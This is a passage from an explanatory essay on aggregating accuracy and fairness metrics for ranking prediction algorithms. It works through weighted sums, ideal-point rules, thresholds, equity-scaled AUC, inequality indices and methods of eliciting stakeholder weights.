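A is more accurate and C has the smaller gap. With the reciprocal utility, A wins only if the Brier score gets more than 94% of the weight, but with the logarithm, 64% is enough. Switching to the logarithm was supposed to penalize unfairness more, yet it makes it much easier for the less fair algorithm to win.

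Reciprocals also imply strange choices between lotteries, which these utilities govern. An evaluator who uses 1/gap would rather toss a coin between a gap of .01 and a gap of .99 (an expected utility of about 50.5) than accept a gap of .02 for certain (a utility of 50). Hardly anyone who cares about fairness would take that bet. And when a gap is zero, as B's true positive gap is, both the reciprocal and the logarithm are infinite. B would then beat every algorithm with a gap above zero, however small the weight on fairness, and would tie with an algorithm that flags nobody, since that algorithm's gap is also zero. Kinney avoids this by assuming that no measure reaches its best value.

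Changing the utility function may also change what a weight means. Harsanyi's theorem starts from one given set of utility functions and yields weights for that set. Sen objected that a proper foundation for utilitarianism should fix the weights independently of the utilities. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994), Mongin answered with a version in which the same weights apply to every set of utility functions, but it needs an extra condition similar to Arrow's independence. Kinney's proposition, like Harsanyi's original theorem, yields weights for one given set of utility functions, so it doesn't guarantee that a weight of one third on equal opportunity expresses the same priority with the logarithm as with the reciprocal.

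The illustration involves only one algorithm, so it can't show whether a weighted sum ranks algorithms sensibly. Kinney hoped to collect data on how people judge the relative importance of accuracy and fairness, to find out how well the model describes them. Neither that study nor a published reply to the argument seems to have appeared. A good test would be to ask people which of the clinic's two systems they prefer. Anyone who prefers one, and cares only about the number of patients flagged and the gap between the groups, isn't adding a utility for the number to a separate utility for the gap.

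## Which other rules are there, and when do they choose differently?

An agency that uses a weighted sum of the raw share correct and selection gap can never rank B first, whatever weight it picks, even though B is Pareto-optimal and looks like the natural compromise. A beats B if a point of accuracy is worth more than 3.33 points of gap, and C beats B if it is worth less than 10. At least one of these conditions holds for any weight.

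On a graph of accuracy against the gap, the straight line between A and C passes through an accuracy of .772 at a gap of .10, where B's accuracy is only .760. B therefore sits in a dent below the line, and a weighted sum can't pick it because it only picks points on the outer edge. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) makes the same point about neural networks, where the set of Pareto-optimal trade-offs may well have such dents. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) constructs a closely parallel example with three Pareto-optimal treatment policies. A weighted sum finds only two of them and misses the one with the highest value.

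The agency could still rank B first with a sum if it curved the utility scale for the gap, as in the previous section, or it could use another kind of rule.

### Distance from an ideal point

The ideal point combines the best available value of each measure. Here that is A's accuracy of .805 and C's gap of 0, which no single algorithm achieves. The agency measures how far each algorithm falls short of the ideal, divides by the range of the measure, and chooses the algorithm whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

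$$\text{score} = \max_k \; w_k \, \frac{|\text{best}_k - x_k|}{|\text{best}_k - \text{worst}_k|}.$$

| Shortfall | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0 | .82 | 1 |
| Selection gap | 1 | .40 | 0 |
| Largest | 1 | **.82** | 1 |

With equal weights, B wins. If the weights add up to 1, A wins when the gap's weight is below .45, C wins when it is above .71, and B wins in between. Unlike the raw sum, this rule can select any of the three. Javaloy and colleagues credit Zeleny (1973) with the general idea of choosing the model closest to the ideal, and Bowman (1976) with the weighted version above, called the weighted Tchebycheff rule. Their method, COPA, applies the same rule to ranks when p = ∞.

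Another way to measure distance is to add the two shortfalls. This is equivalent to using the weighted sum, and B comes last with 1.22. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares instead gives .91 for B and 1 for A and C, so B wins again. India's national standard for AI fairness uses a similar root-mean-square formula.

B narrowly beats C under the largest-shortfall rule because it classifies 10 more people in 1,000 correctly. C's 10-point advantage on the selection gap does not affect the result, because the rule uses only each algorithm's worst measure. For the same reason, an algorithm with B's accuracy and half B's selection gap would only tie with B. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* uses a version of the rule with a second step to break such ties.

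The rule also has the scaling problem. Adding the useless algorithm D widens the range of accuracy, which lowers B's largest shortfall to .40 and C's to .27, so C wins. Leaving the measures unscaled is no better. Javaloy and colleagues tried the rule on two kinds of error, one ranging from 0 to .2 and the other from .5 to 3. Unless the first had a weight of at least .75, it had no effect on which solution the rule chose.

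### Randomising between A and C

A defender of the weighted sum can reply that B should not be chosen. Suppose the agency uses A for each case with probability .4 and C with probability .6. On average, it will classify 772 of the 1,000 people correctly and flag 44% of group 1 and 34% of group 2. The selection gap is .10, the same as B's, and 12 more people get a correct prediction than with B. If the agency can use such mixtures, B is no longer Pareto-optimal on these two measures.

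Kinney's definition of a prediction algorithm covers this mixture because it lets the algorithm draw its output at random. Javaloy and colleagues, by contrast, choose among trained models, and connect the models in their graphs only as a visual aid.

The agency would have to make a separate draw for each case. If it tossed one coin to decide which algorithm to use for everyone, the expected gap might be .10, but the actual gap would be .25 or 0.

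The reply also depends on leaving out the other measures:

| Measure (lower is better) | B | 40% A, 60% C |
|---|---|---|
| True positive gap | 0 | .036 |
| False positive gap | 0 | .030 |
| Precision gap | .178 | .214 |

B is better than the mixture on all three, so an agency that cares about equal error rates can prefer B. The mixture still does surprisingly well. Its true positive gap is smaller than A's or C's because A favours group 1 and C favours group 2, and these effects partly cancel out.

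It is harder to say whether the lottery is acceptable. A and C disagree about at least 125 of the 1,000 people, since A flags 50 more than C in group 1 and C flags 75 more than A in group 2, and the draw decides the result for everyone they disagree about. Individual fairness requires similar treatment of similar people. The mixture meets this requirement if treatment means the chance of being flagged, because two people with the same file face the same chance, but not if treatment means what actually happens to them.

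Whether a random draw is acceptable probably depends on what a flag leads to. When a clinic has fewer places than patients with equally strong claims, Diamond's argument for tossing a coin applies. But a defendant in custody could complain that the same file would have led to his release if the draw had gone the other way, and the court could offer no reason related to him.

If A and C are the same risk score with different cut-offs for the two groups, the agency can usually do about as well as the lottery by choosing cut-offs in between, without making anyone's result depend on chance.

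### Limits and priority orders

Many institutions set a limit on one measure and optimise another. The agency might choose the most accurate algorithm whose selection gap is no greater than t:

| Limit t | Algorithms allowed | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| .25 or more | A, B, C | A |
| at least .10 but below .25 | B, C | B |
| below .10 | C | C |

The rule chooses B over a wide range of limits, without a mixture or curved scale. It is also easy to explain and check. Its weakness is that a small change near the limit can reverse the choice. Suppose t is .10, which B meets exactly by flagging 225 people in group 1 and 175 in group 2. If B had flagged one more person in group 1, its gap would have been .102, and the agency would have had to adopt C and accept about 10 more errors per 1,000 people. With groups of 500, the standard error of B's gap is about .03, so an algorithm whose true gap is exactly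 .10 would fail the test about half the time by chance.

Limits also imply odd exchange rates between accuracy and the gap. No gain in accuracy can make up for exceeding the limit by even .001, so an algorithm with a share correct of .90 and a gap of .101 would lose to B. Below the limit, a smaller gap doesn't count in an algorithm's favor, so a developer has no reason to keep reducing it.

Limits on measures that seem similar can lead to different choices. The .80 ratio test mentioned earlier is the four-fifths rule from US employment discrimination law. If a flag is the favourable prediction, the ratio is .50 for A, .78 for B and 1 for C, so only C passes. B would also have passed with five more flags in group 2.

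In *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, Lucas and colleagues applied this rule to models that predict which patients will return to hospital after surgery for colorectal cancer, using data on 112,077 patients. The models passed for Black patients compared with white patients and failed only for a mixed "Other" category, which made up less than 6% of the patients and may have included people whose race was misclassified. But they had significantly different false positive and false negative rates across racial groups. The four-fifths rule is a screening test, and passing it doesn't show that an algorithm is fair by any other measure.

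If the agency doesn't know which limit to set, it can try many and see which algorithm each one leads to. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, discusses an experiment by Liu and Vicente, who predicted salaries while limiting disparities by gender or race. They compared varying the limit with a method that searches for many Pareto-optimal solutions at once. Each method found better trade-offs than the other in some regions. Champion concludes that the aim of finding Pareto-optimal solutions isn't enough to choose between the methods, and that the choice has to depend on other considerations, such as how much computation each method needs and how precisely the result matches the user's priorities.

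*Fair Enough* (2023) also looks at the whole range of trade-offs. It plots performance against fairness for each method of reducing bias in language-processing models and scores the method by the area under the curve. The score helps researchers compare methods, but an agency still has to choose one algorithm from the curve.

Under a strict priority order, the agency compares algorithms on its most important measure and uses the next one only to break ties. If accuracy comes first, the order is A, B, C, and if the selection gap comes first, it is C, B, A, so B can't win either way. Putting the gap first also lets a very small change decide the winner. C has the same gap as an algorithm that flags nobody, and ranks above it only because C is more accurate. If C had flagged one more person in either group, its gap would have been .002, and the algorithm that flags nobody would have come first.

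The agency could relax the order by treating small differences as ties. Suppose it counts two algorithms as equally accurate if they are within .05 of each other, and then prefers the one with the smaller gap. B beats A because their accuracy differs by only .045 and B has the smaller gap. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because it is more accurate by .055, which is too large a difference to count as a tie. These preferences form a cycle, so the rule doesn't give a ranking.

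### Products and interactions

Instead of adding the measures, the agency could multiply them:

$$\text{score} = \text{share correct} \times (1 - \text{selection gap}).$$

Under the product rule, A scores .604, B .684 and C .750, so C ranks first. Unlike a sum, a product gives the same ranking whether the measures are proportions or percentages, because switching between them multiplies every score by the same number. Moving the zero point, however, can change the ranking. If the agency counts only accuracy above .60, the accuracy of an algorithm that flags nobody, the scores become .154 for A, .144 for B and .150 for C, and A ranks first. An advantage of this version is that the algorithm that flags nobody scores 0, even though it has no fairness gap.

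Multiplying the share correct by (1 − gap) would give the agency the same ranking as adding ln(share correct) and ln(1 − gap), because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The product and the sum of logarithms differ only when the results are uncertain, and in that case Pareto indifference rules out the product.

When nothing is uncertain, what does justify a sum? The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard answer in 1960, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it a working tool of decision analysis in the 1970s. They call a set of measures preferentially independent of the rest if the ranking of options that differ only on that set never depends on the values of the others. Suppose there are at least three measures that matter, and small changes in them never cause sudden jumps in the ranking. Then the agency can represent its ranking by a sum,

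$$V(x_1, \dots, x_n) = v_1(x_1) + \dots + v_n(x_n),$$

exactly when every set of measures is preferentially independent of the rest.

With two measures, this condition is too weak, because it only requires that more accuracy is always better and a smaller gap is always better. The agency needs a further test, which uses three levels of accuracy, a₁, a₂ and a₃, and three levels of fairness, f₁, f₂ and f₃. If (a₁, f₂) is as good as (a₂, f₁), and (a₂, f₃) is as good as (a₃, f₂), then (a₁, f₃) must be as good as (a₃, f₁). A sum requires this because adding the equations for the first two ties cancels the terms for a₂ and f₂, leaving the third tie.

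Independence fails if fairness matters more when accuracy is low, a possibility that Kinney mentions. In the running example, even a perfect algorithm would have a selection gap of .20. An agency might therefore tolerate a selection gap in a very accurate algorithm, where it mostly reflects the base rates, but object to the same gap in an inaccurate one, where it may come from errors.

Suppose the agency uses the share correct, the selection gap and the precision gap to compare two algorithms. The first has a selection gap of .20 and a precision gap of .05, and the second has a selection gap of .05 and a precision gap of .20. The agency prefers the first if both are right 90% of the time, but the second if both are right 70% of the time. No sum with a separate term for each measure can produce this reversal, because the accuracy term is the same for both algorithms and cancels out.

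A simple score that allows for it is

$$\text{share correct} - k \times \text{share wrong} \times \text{selection gap},$$

in which the gap counts for more as errors increase. With k = 1, A scores .756, B .736 and C .750, so A wins. C takes over once k exceeds 1.13. B never wins, so allowing an interaction doesn't by itself favour compromise.

### Equity-scaled AUC

Researchers in medical imaging often use a score that divides accuracy by a measure of unfairness. Their usual measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives .5 and a perfect model gives 1. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness*, introduced the equity-scaled version:

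$$\text{ES-AUC} = \frac{\text{AUC}}{1 + \sum_g |\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_g|},$$

where AUC_g is the AUC within group g. If every group has the same AUC as the whole population, the ES-AUC equals the AUC, and otherwise it is lower.

They proposed it because a model can have small fairness gaps and still perform equally badly for everyone, which they consider unacceptable in medicine. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) raises the same worry about fairness constraints, since a useless model with an AUC of .5 in every group can satisfy them. Such a model has an ES-AUC of only .5.

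ES-AUC is now common. *FairEnc* (2026) uses it for glaucoma detection. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) uses it to measure fairness, alongside the ordinary AUC, in systems that divide cases between a model and clinicians. Using it to measure fairness is questionable because ES-AUC already includes the AUC, so a more accurate model can look fairer even when the differences between groups haven't changed.

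Luo and colleagues tested ten methods of detecting glaucoma from eye scans, using data on 3,300 patients with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white patients. One was their own method, FIN, which adjusts the model's internal features separately for each group. Another combined FIN with an existing fairness method, FSCL+. The two methods rank differently on AUC and ES-AUC (all in percentages):

| | FIN with FSCL+ | FIN alone |
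|---|---|---|
| AUC | **86.40** | 86.12 |
| AUC, Asian patients | 88.39 | 88.02 |
| AUC, Black patients | 81.17 | 82.15 |
| AUC, white patients | 88.96 | 86.26 |
| ES-AUC | 78.69 | **81.00** |

The three deviations from the overall AUC add up to 9.78 points for the combined method, so its score is 86.40/1.0978, or about 78.7. For FIN alone, they add up to 6.01 points. FIN alone works better for Black patients, whom every method serves worst, which is a reason to accept the reversal. But nearly two thirds of the reduction in the deviations comes from white patients, whose AUC fell by 2.7 points to about the overall level.

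This points to a serious fault in the formula. Suppose two groups have AUCs of .85 and .80, and the overall AUC is halfway between them. The ES-AUC is then .825/1.05 = .786. If the better-served group's AUC rises to .95 and the other group's stays the same, the ES-AUC falls to .875/1.15 = .761, even though neither group is worse off. Lowering the better-served group's AUC to .80 instead raises the ES-AUC to .80.

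The numbers in this example aren't special. Write h for the higher group AUC and l for the lower one, and keep the overall AUC halfway between them. Then

$$\text{ES-AUC} = \frac{(h+l)/2}{1+h-l}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{ES-AUC}}{\partial h} = \frac{1-2l}{2(1+h-l)^2}.$$

The derivative is negative whenever l is above .5. So for every model that does better than chance in both groups, improving only the better-served group lowers the score. A real overall AUC needn't lie exactly halfway between the groups' AUCs, because it also compares patients from different groups, but the effect appears in published results. When Luo and colleagues compared Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients, a standard technique called batch normalisation had a higher AUC than the fairness method FSCL in both groups (94.44 against 87.59, and 84.72 against 84.21). It also had a higher overall AUC, but a lower ES-AUC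 (77.43 against 81.65).

Luo and colleagues write that fairness techniques should at least not reduce performance overall or for any group. A score that ranks FSCL above batch normalisation here doesn't fit that aim.

Another problem is that the formula counts every group's deviation equally, however small the group. Hispanic patients make up 2.6% of the data, or perhaps 23 of the 900 people in the test set, so their AUC is very uncertain. The effect is stronger for marital status, where FSCL+ had an overall AUC of 85.42 but an ES-AUC of only 54.24, mostly because its AUC for legally separated patients was 37.20. These patients make up 1.2% of the data, which would be about 11 people in the test set.

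A high ES-AUC is also weak evidence of other kinds of fairness. In the racial comparison, FIN alone had the highest ES-AUC of the ten methods, but also the widest gaps in selection (17 points) and error rates (15 points). Some selection gap is expected because 61.4% of the Black patients had glaucoma, compared with 47.4% of the Asian patients. Luo and colleagues take such conflicts as evidence against the older metrics, but the conflicts could equally be a reason to report those metrics alongside ES-AUC.

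The same is true of A, B and C. If the agency applies the formula to the share correct in each group, A scores .797, B .745 and C .735. A has the highest score because all three algorithms are almost equally accurate for both groups. If the agency instead divides the share correct by 1 plus the selection gap, A scores .644, B .691 and C .750, so C has the highest score.

In *FairSeg*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023) extended equity scaling to programs that outline parts of the eye in an image. They measured accuracy by the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the predicted outline matches the true one exactly. In one comparison, their method was more accurate than a rival method for both men and women but had a lower equity-scaled score (.8642 against .8669). This is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems, because the published overall Dice for their method (.8702) is lower than its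 Dice for either sex (.8718 and .8756). If the overall figure is meant to be an average over all patients, it must be wrong, and correcting it would give their method the higher equity-scaled score.

*FairMedFM* (2024) replaces the sum of deviations with the standard deviation across groups. Tian and colleagues considered this version but found it barely changed the scores. Using the standard deviation reduces the penalty but doesn't remove the fault, since improving the better-served group still widens the spread.

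There are two simple ways to avoid rewarding a model for getting worse. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) requires a model to meet two conditions, one on the change in overall AUC and one on the change in the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. This is meant to separate models that help the worst-served group from those that only harm the best-served one. The other way is to score a model by its result for the worst-served group, which Champion lists as minimax fairness. That score never falls when another group gains. It would rank batch normalisation above FSCL, and A above B and C.

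### Inequality indices

The rules so far compare groups. Economists who study incomes have measures of inequality that take everyone into account at once, and Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, applied these to predictions. They first assign each person a benefit. If a flag is something people want, such as a loan, the benefit is

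$$b_i = \text{prediction}_i - \text{outcome}_i + 1,$$

with 1 for a flag or a positive outcome and 0 otherwise. A person who gets the loan without deserving it has a benefit of 2, a correct prediction gives 1, and someone wrongly refused gets 0. The next step is to calculate how unequal the benefits are. One of the indices they use, from a family called generalised entropy, is

$$I = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(\frac{b_i}{\mu}\right)^2 - 1\right],$$

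where n is the number of people and μ is their average benefit. It is zero when everyone has the same benefit.

Speicher and colleagues defend such indices by the axioms they satisfy. For example, it must not matter who receives which benefit, and a transfer from someone with more to someone with less must reduce inequality. The generalised entropy indices also split exactly into a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

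| Inequality | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups | .000 | .001 | .005 |
| Within groups | .102 | .119 | .120 |
| Total | **.102** | .120 | .125 |

A ranks first, and almost all the inequality is within the groups. C has the most between-group inequality although it flags both groups equally, because this benefit function compares what people get with what they deserve. C wrongly refuses 85 people in group 1 and wrongly accepts 35, while in group 2 it wrongly refuses 40 and wrongly accepts 90.

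The totals are closely related to accuracy. When false positives and false negatives are equally common, as they are for B and C, the average benefit is 1 and the index is half the share of predictions that are wrong. Speicher and colleagues illustrate their measure with two classifiers for ten people that score .2 and .3. The first makes four mistakes and the second makes six, each with as many false positives as false negatives, so the index gives no information here beyond the share correct.

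It is more informative when the benefit doesn't depend on accuracy. To reflect statistical parity, Speicher and colleagues give everyone who is flagged a benefit of 1 and everyone else 0. The total is then .833 for A and .750 for both B and C. Moving from B to C removes the between-group part, .008, but adds the same amount within the groups. In their experiments, methods designed to remove between-group unfairness sometimes increased within-group unfairness by even more, so the total was higher than for ordinary training.

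The index can't be an overall score by itself, because it measures only relative differences in benefit. With the first benefit function, an algorithm that flags all 1,000 people gives 600 of them a benefit of 2 and the other 400 a benefit of 1. Its index is .047, less than half of A's, although it is right only 40% of the time. The index also depends on the benefit values 0, 1 and 2, and Speicher and colleagues accept that other values might suit other tasks.

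Their indices are now part of AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit for checking algorithms for bias. Heidari and other colleagues followed up the same year with *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, which considers how large people's benefits are as well as how equally they are distributed. It uses the resulting welfare measure as a constraint on training, so the algorithm still has to minimise its prediction errors.

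## Where do the weights come from?

Most of these rules need weights, whether the agency adds up the measures or looks only at the largest shortfall. Dynaboard calculated its exchange rates from the models on the leaderboard, so they didn't reflect anyone's preferences. An agency that wants its weights to reflect preferences has to decide whose preferences to use and then find out what they are.

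### Equal weights

Giving every measure the same weight is still a decision about weights, because each fairness measure the agency adds reduces accuracy's share of the weight. The result therefore depends on which measures are on the list, as it does with Borda's points. Suppose the agency uses all five measures for A, B and C, and subtracts the four gaps from the share correct. It could give each measure one fifth of the weight, or give accuracy one half and each gap one eighth.

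| Weights | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth for each measure | .035 | .096 | .057 | B, C, A |
| One half for accuracy, one eighth for each gap | .324 | .345 | .317 | B, A, C |

The first scheme weights the five measures equally, and the second weights accuracy and fairness equally. B ranks first under both, but the agency's second choice changes from C under the first scheme to A under the second.

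Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, used equal weights to choose among neural networks that sort images of cervical cells into five classes. Their score has eight measures at one eighth each. Three concern classification: the share correct, the AUC, and an average of the F1 scores for the five classes. The other five concern how far a doctor can rely on the network's stated confidence:

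- the Brier score
- the logarithmic score
- the calibration error, or how far the network's confidence is from its actual share correct
- the calibration error for the worst class
- a measure of how quickly errors fall when the network refers its least certain cases to a specialist

Reliability therefore gets 62.5% of the weight and classification 37.5%. Several measures also overlap, since the two calibration errors are closely related and the Brier and logarithmic scores both evaluate the same probabilities. If Albzour and Lam had first split the weight equally between classification and reliability, each classification measure would have counted for 16.7% and each reliability measure for 10%, instead of 12.5% each.

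They may well want reliability to count for more, since they argue that accuracy alone isn't enough for clinical use. That would be a reason to give reliability five eighths of the weight, but weighting every measure equally is not. Their checks don't justify that share either. When they dropped any one measure, the winning pair of networks still came first, but dropping one of two overlapping measures leaves the other in the score. The pair also came first under 96.8% of 5,000 random weightings, but random weights that favour no measure still give reliability five eighths on average.

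Equal weights are easiest to defend when the measures are on comparable scales, measure different things, and nobody has a reason to rank one above another. Grouping related measures before weighting them helps, but the agency then has to justify its choice of groups.

### Weights inferred from choices

Someone who can't state a weight may still be able to say which of two algorithms she would rather use. Suppose she cares only about the share correct, with weight w, and the true positive gap, with weight 1 − w. If she is indifferent between A and B, then

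$$.805w - .20(1-w) = .760w, \quad \text{so} \quad w = \frac{.20}{.245} \approx .82.$$

With a weight of .82 on accuracy, she would still accept 45 more errors per 1,000 people to close a gap of 20 points. If she prefers B to A instead, her weight on accuracy is below .82. If she also prefers A to C, it is above .70. Asking her to choose between B and C would reveal nothing about her weight, because B is better on both measures.

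Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, turned this idea into a procedure for finding all the weights in a score. With two outcomes and two groups, they assume that the person wants to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,(a_1\,\text{FPR} + a_2\,\text{FNR}) + \lambda\,(b_1\,\text{FPR gap} + b_2\,\text{FNR gap}),$$

where the first two rates are for everyone together. The a's are the weights on the two kinds of error, the b's are the weights on the gaps between the groups, and λ sets the balance between errors and gaps. The FNR gap is the same as the true positive gap. The person sees pairs of algorithms and picks the better one in each pair, and the procedure has three steps:

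1. **Errors.** Every algorithm shown has the same error rates in both groups, so there are no gaps and the answers depend only on the a's. A search narrows down their ratio, halving the remaining range with every four comparisons.
2. **Gaps.** Group 2 now gets an algorithm that flags everyone, while the error rates in group 1 vary. Because nobody can have a higher FPR or a lower FNR than group 2, the direction of each gap is fixed and the absolute differences become ordinary subtractions. The search works as before. After a second round, in which group 2 gets an algorithm that flags nobody, the ratio of the b's can be calculated.
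3. **Balance.** Group 2 gets random flags, with both error rates at .5, and group 1 gets higher error rates than that. A last search finds the λ that best fits the person's choices.

At the precision Hiranandani and colleagues used, their formulas imply about 550 comparisons for two groups, 1,200 for three and 3,600 for five. Their search goes through every weight four times, which is unnecessary with only two outcomes. A coarser search without the repetition would need about 80 comparisons for two groups, which a committee might tolerate but which would probably be too many for a public survey.

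The assumptions are a bigger problem than the number of questions. The person must have fixed weights and must answer correctly unless the two algorithms are nearly tied. She must also judge algorithms only by the error rates in each group, which leaves out individual fairness, and the formula omits the selection gap and the precision gap. The guarantee also excludes anyone who weights the two kinds of error in the same proportion in both halves of the formula, because the third step can then fail to find λ. This includes anyone who gives the two error rates equal weight and the two gaps equal weight, which is a natural position.

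The questions are also strange. In the second step, the person has to compare algorithms that flag everyone in one group and only some people in the other. A real official would probably reject both. The procedure then uses her answers about these extreme cases to set weights for ordinary ones, which works only if her preferences are linear across the whole range, from ordinary cases to extreme ones.

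Hiranandani and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated respondents. It recovered weights close to the respondents' own and ranked real classifiers almost exactly as they did. But the simulated respondents had preferences of the form the procedure assumes, so the test shows that the search works, not that people have such preferences.

A follow-up paper, *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020), includes a small trial in which ten people compared algorithms for diagnosing breast cancer. The search inferred how much each person valued a true positive relative to a true negative, but the trial included no fairness measure. The ratio ranged from about 1.8 to 31 across the ten people. On 15 further comparisons, the inferred weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's choices, though the paper states that it has no baseline for these results. Since all ten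 people put most of the weight on true positives, a single set of weights for everyone might have predicted their choices nearly as well.

### Asking about importance directly

A quicker method is to ask people how important each measure is. The best-known version is the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. The person compares the measures two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose an official gives these answers, where each number says how many times more important the row is than the column:

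| | Accuracy | Selection gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Selection gap | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| True positive gap | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

We multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root of each product, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives weights of .64, .26 and .10. With three measures, this method gives the same answer as Saaty's own calculation.

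Her answers aren't quite consistent. If accuracy is three times as important as the selection gap, which is three times as important as the true positive gap, then accuracy should be nine times as important as the true positive gap, not five. Saaty's consistency ratio compares this kind of discrepancy with what random answers would produce. Hers is about .03, and the usual limit is .10. The scale can also cause inconsistency, because it stops at 9. Someone who answers 5 to each of the first two questions would need to answer 25 to the third. Even the closest available answer, 9, gives a ratio of about .10, right at the limit.

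Even when the official's answers are consistent, the ranking depends on how each measure is scaled, because a weight has meaning only relative to a scale. Her weights give the ranking C, B, A when applied to the raw values, but A, B, C when each measure is first put on the min-max scale. We can't tell from her answers which ranking she wants.

Decision analysts deal with this by asking about specific changes, a method they call swing weighting. The official would say, for instance, whether raising the share correct from .750 to .805 matters more than cutting the selection gap from .25 to 0. This question is better, but people don't answer it reliably. In 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber reported that people adjust their weights too little when the range of a measure changes. Weber and other colleagues found in 1988 that people give a concern more total weight when it appears as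 several measures instead of one. A long list of fairness gaps could therefore inflate the weight on fairness even when people choose the weights themselves.

Some researchers ask both kinds of question. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026), a study of what would persuade people to share data for checking algorithms, has participants choose between complete designs and also rank the features directly. It treats the ranking as a simple statement of importance and the choices as closer to real decisions. The choices are more useful for an overall score because they show what someone would give up.

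### What surveys have found

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States for *People can change, and patterns can be broken*. Each person considered one of four uses of an algorithm. Some had to choose between fairness and accuracy by picking one of four algorithms, which ranged from one that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that doesn't favour brunettes but is highly inaccurate.

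| Use | Chose one of the two more accurate options | Chose the most accurate and most biased option |
|---|---|---|
| Prison sentencing | 80% | 45% |
| Medical insurance | 78% | 45% |
| Mortgages | 75% | 43% |
| Hiring | 68% | 37% |

Most people put accuracy first, though less often for hiring. Turning these results into weights would be a mistake. The options have no numbers, so we can't tell how many errors participants would accept for a given reduction in bias. Brunettes also have no history of being excluded from jobs or mortgages. Bosri and colleagues kept the wording mild so that people wouldn't just give the socially acceptable answer, but they acknowledge that other wording might have produced different results. In their written comments, participants treated unfair results as a kind of inaccuracy, so some of those who chose accuracy may have thought they were choosing fairness as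 well.

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, came closer to measuring weights. In December 2022 they showed 837 US crowdworkers a table of ten job applicants, with each applicant's race, expertise and actual result, and the predictions of two imaginary algorithms. Each participant chose the algorithm they thought was better for 20 different tables. Yokota and Nakao then estimated each person's weights on seven measures, assuming that the higher an algorithm's weighted sum, the more likely the person was to choose it.

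The participants fell into five clusters. The two largest, which together had 89% of the participants, showed no clear preference on any of the three fairness measures and differed mainly over precision and the true negative rate. The other three clusters had 41, 29 and 22 people and disagreed about fairness. For example, one favoured equal true positive rates, while another favoured equal selection rates and gave equal true positive rates a negative weight.

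Nobody had to choose between higher accuracy and a smaller true positive gap, so the design can't show that nine people in ten don't care about fairness. Both algorithms were right about eight of the ten applicants and disagreed about the other two, so either one algorithm was perfect and the other made two mistakes, or each made one. A perfect algorithm has equal true positive rates, and two algorithms that make one mistake each are equally accurate.

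Another problem with the estimates is how Yokota and Nakao measured two kinds of fairness. They divided the rate for Black applicants by the rate for white applicants, so that 1 is perfectly fair, and then multiplied this ratio by a weight. A positive weight makes a ratio of 1.5 score better than 1, and a negative weight makes .5 score better than 1. Someone who wants a ratio as close to 1 as possible could easily end up with a weight near zero and look indifferent to fairness. The sample was also unusual, because 94.8% of the participants had built a machine-learning model.

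People given more freedom to express their views don't always ask for weights. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 people without AI expertise assessed the fairness of a credit-rating algorithm. They chose different fairness measures for different features of the applicants, and some wanted to require two measures at once or merge parts of several into a new one. They also set limits on unfairness, which were mostly strict but varied by person. These preferences are closer to the rules with limits than to a weighted sum.

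### When people disagree

Kinney leaves the weights open because they probably can't be derived from first principles, and thinks people should settle them by deliberating, individually and together. The weights and the utility functions express values, so they are proper subjects for moral and political debate. Kinney also notes that the weights may have to keep a measure with a wide range from dominating the others. A committee would do well to separate these two jobs by putting the measures on comparable scales before it debates priorities.

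If the committee still disagrees after deliberating, it might average its members' weights, but the average can produce the minority's ranking. Suppose three members judge A, B and C by the share correct and the selection gap. Two of them put a weight of .9 on accuracy and rank them A, C, B. The third puts .5 on each measure and ranks them C, B, A. The average weight on accuracy is .77, which also gives C, B, A, so the majority's favourite comes last.

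Averaging exchange rates leads to the opposite result. For the first two members, a point of accuracy is worth nine points of gap, and for the third it is worth one. The average is 6.3, which gives the majority's ranking, A, C, B. Weights and exchange rates contain the same information, so the committee cannot use the members' views to decide whether to average weights or exchange rates.

The median avoids this difficulty because the middle member's weight of .9 is equivalent to her exchange rate of 9. With two measures and an odd number of members, the median member also agrees with the majority on every pair of algorithms, and nobody can move the median towards her own view by exaggerating. But a minority can have no influence on the median. If 89% of people gave fairness no weight and 11% gave it a weight of .5, the median would be zero and the average only .055. Yokota and Nakao warn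 that averaging can sideline minorities in this way, especially when the majority doesn't care about fairness. With more than two measures, there is usually no median member.

Whether averaging people's weights is defensible depends on why they disagree. If they are all trying to judge the same thing, such as how much harm a wrongful investigation does, their errors may partly cancel out. If they disagree because they have different interests, the average mostly reflects how many people from each group were asked. Taxpayers far outnumber welfare applicants, for example, but it is the applicants whom wrongful investigations harm.

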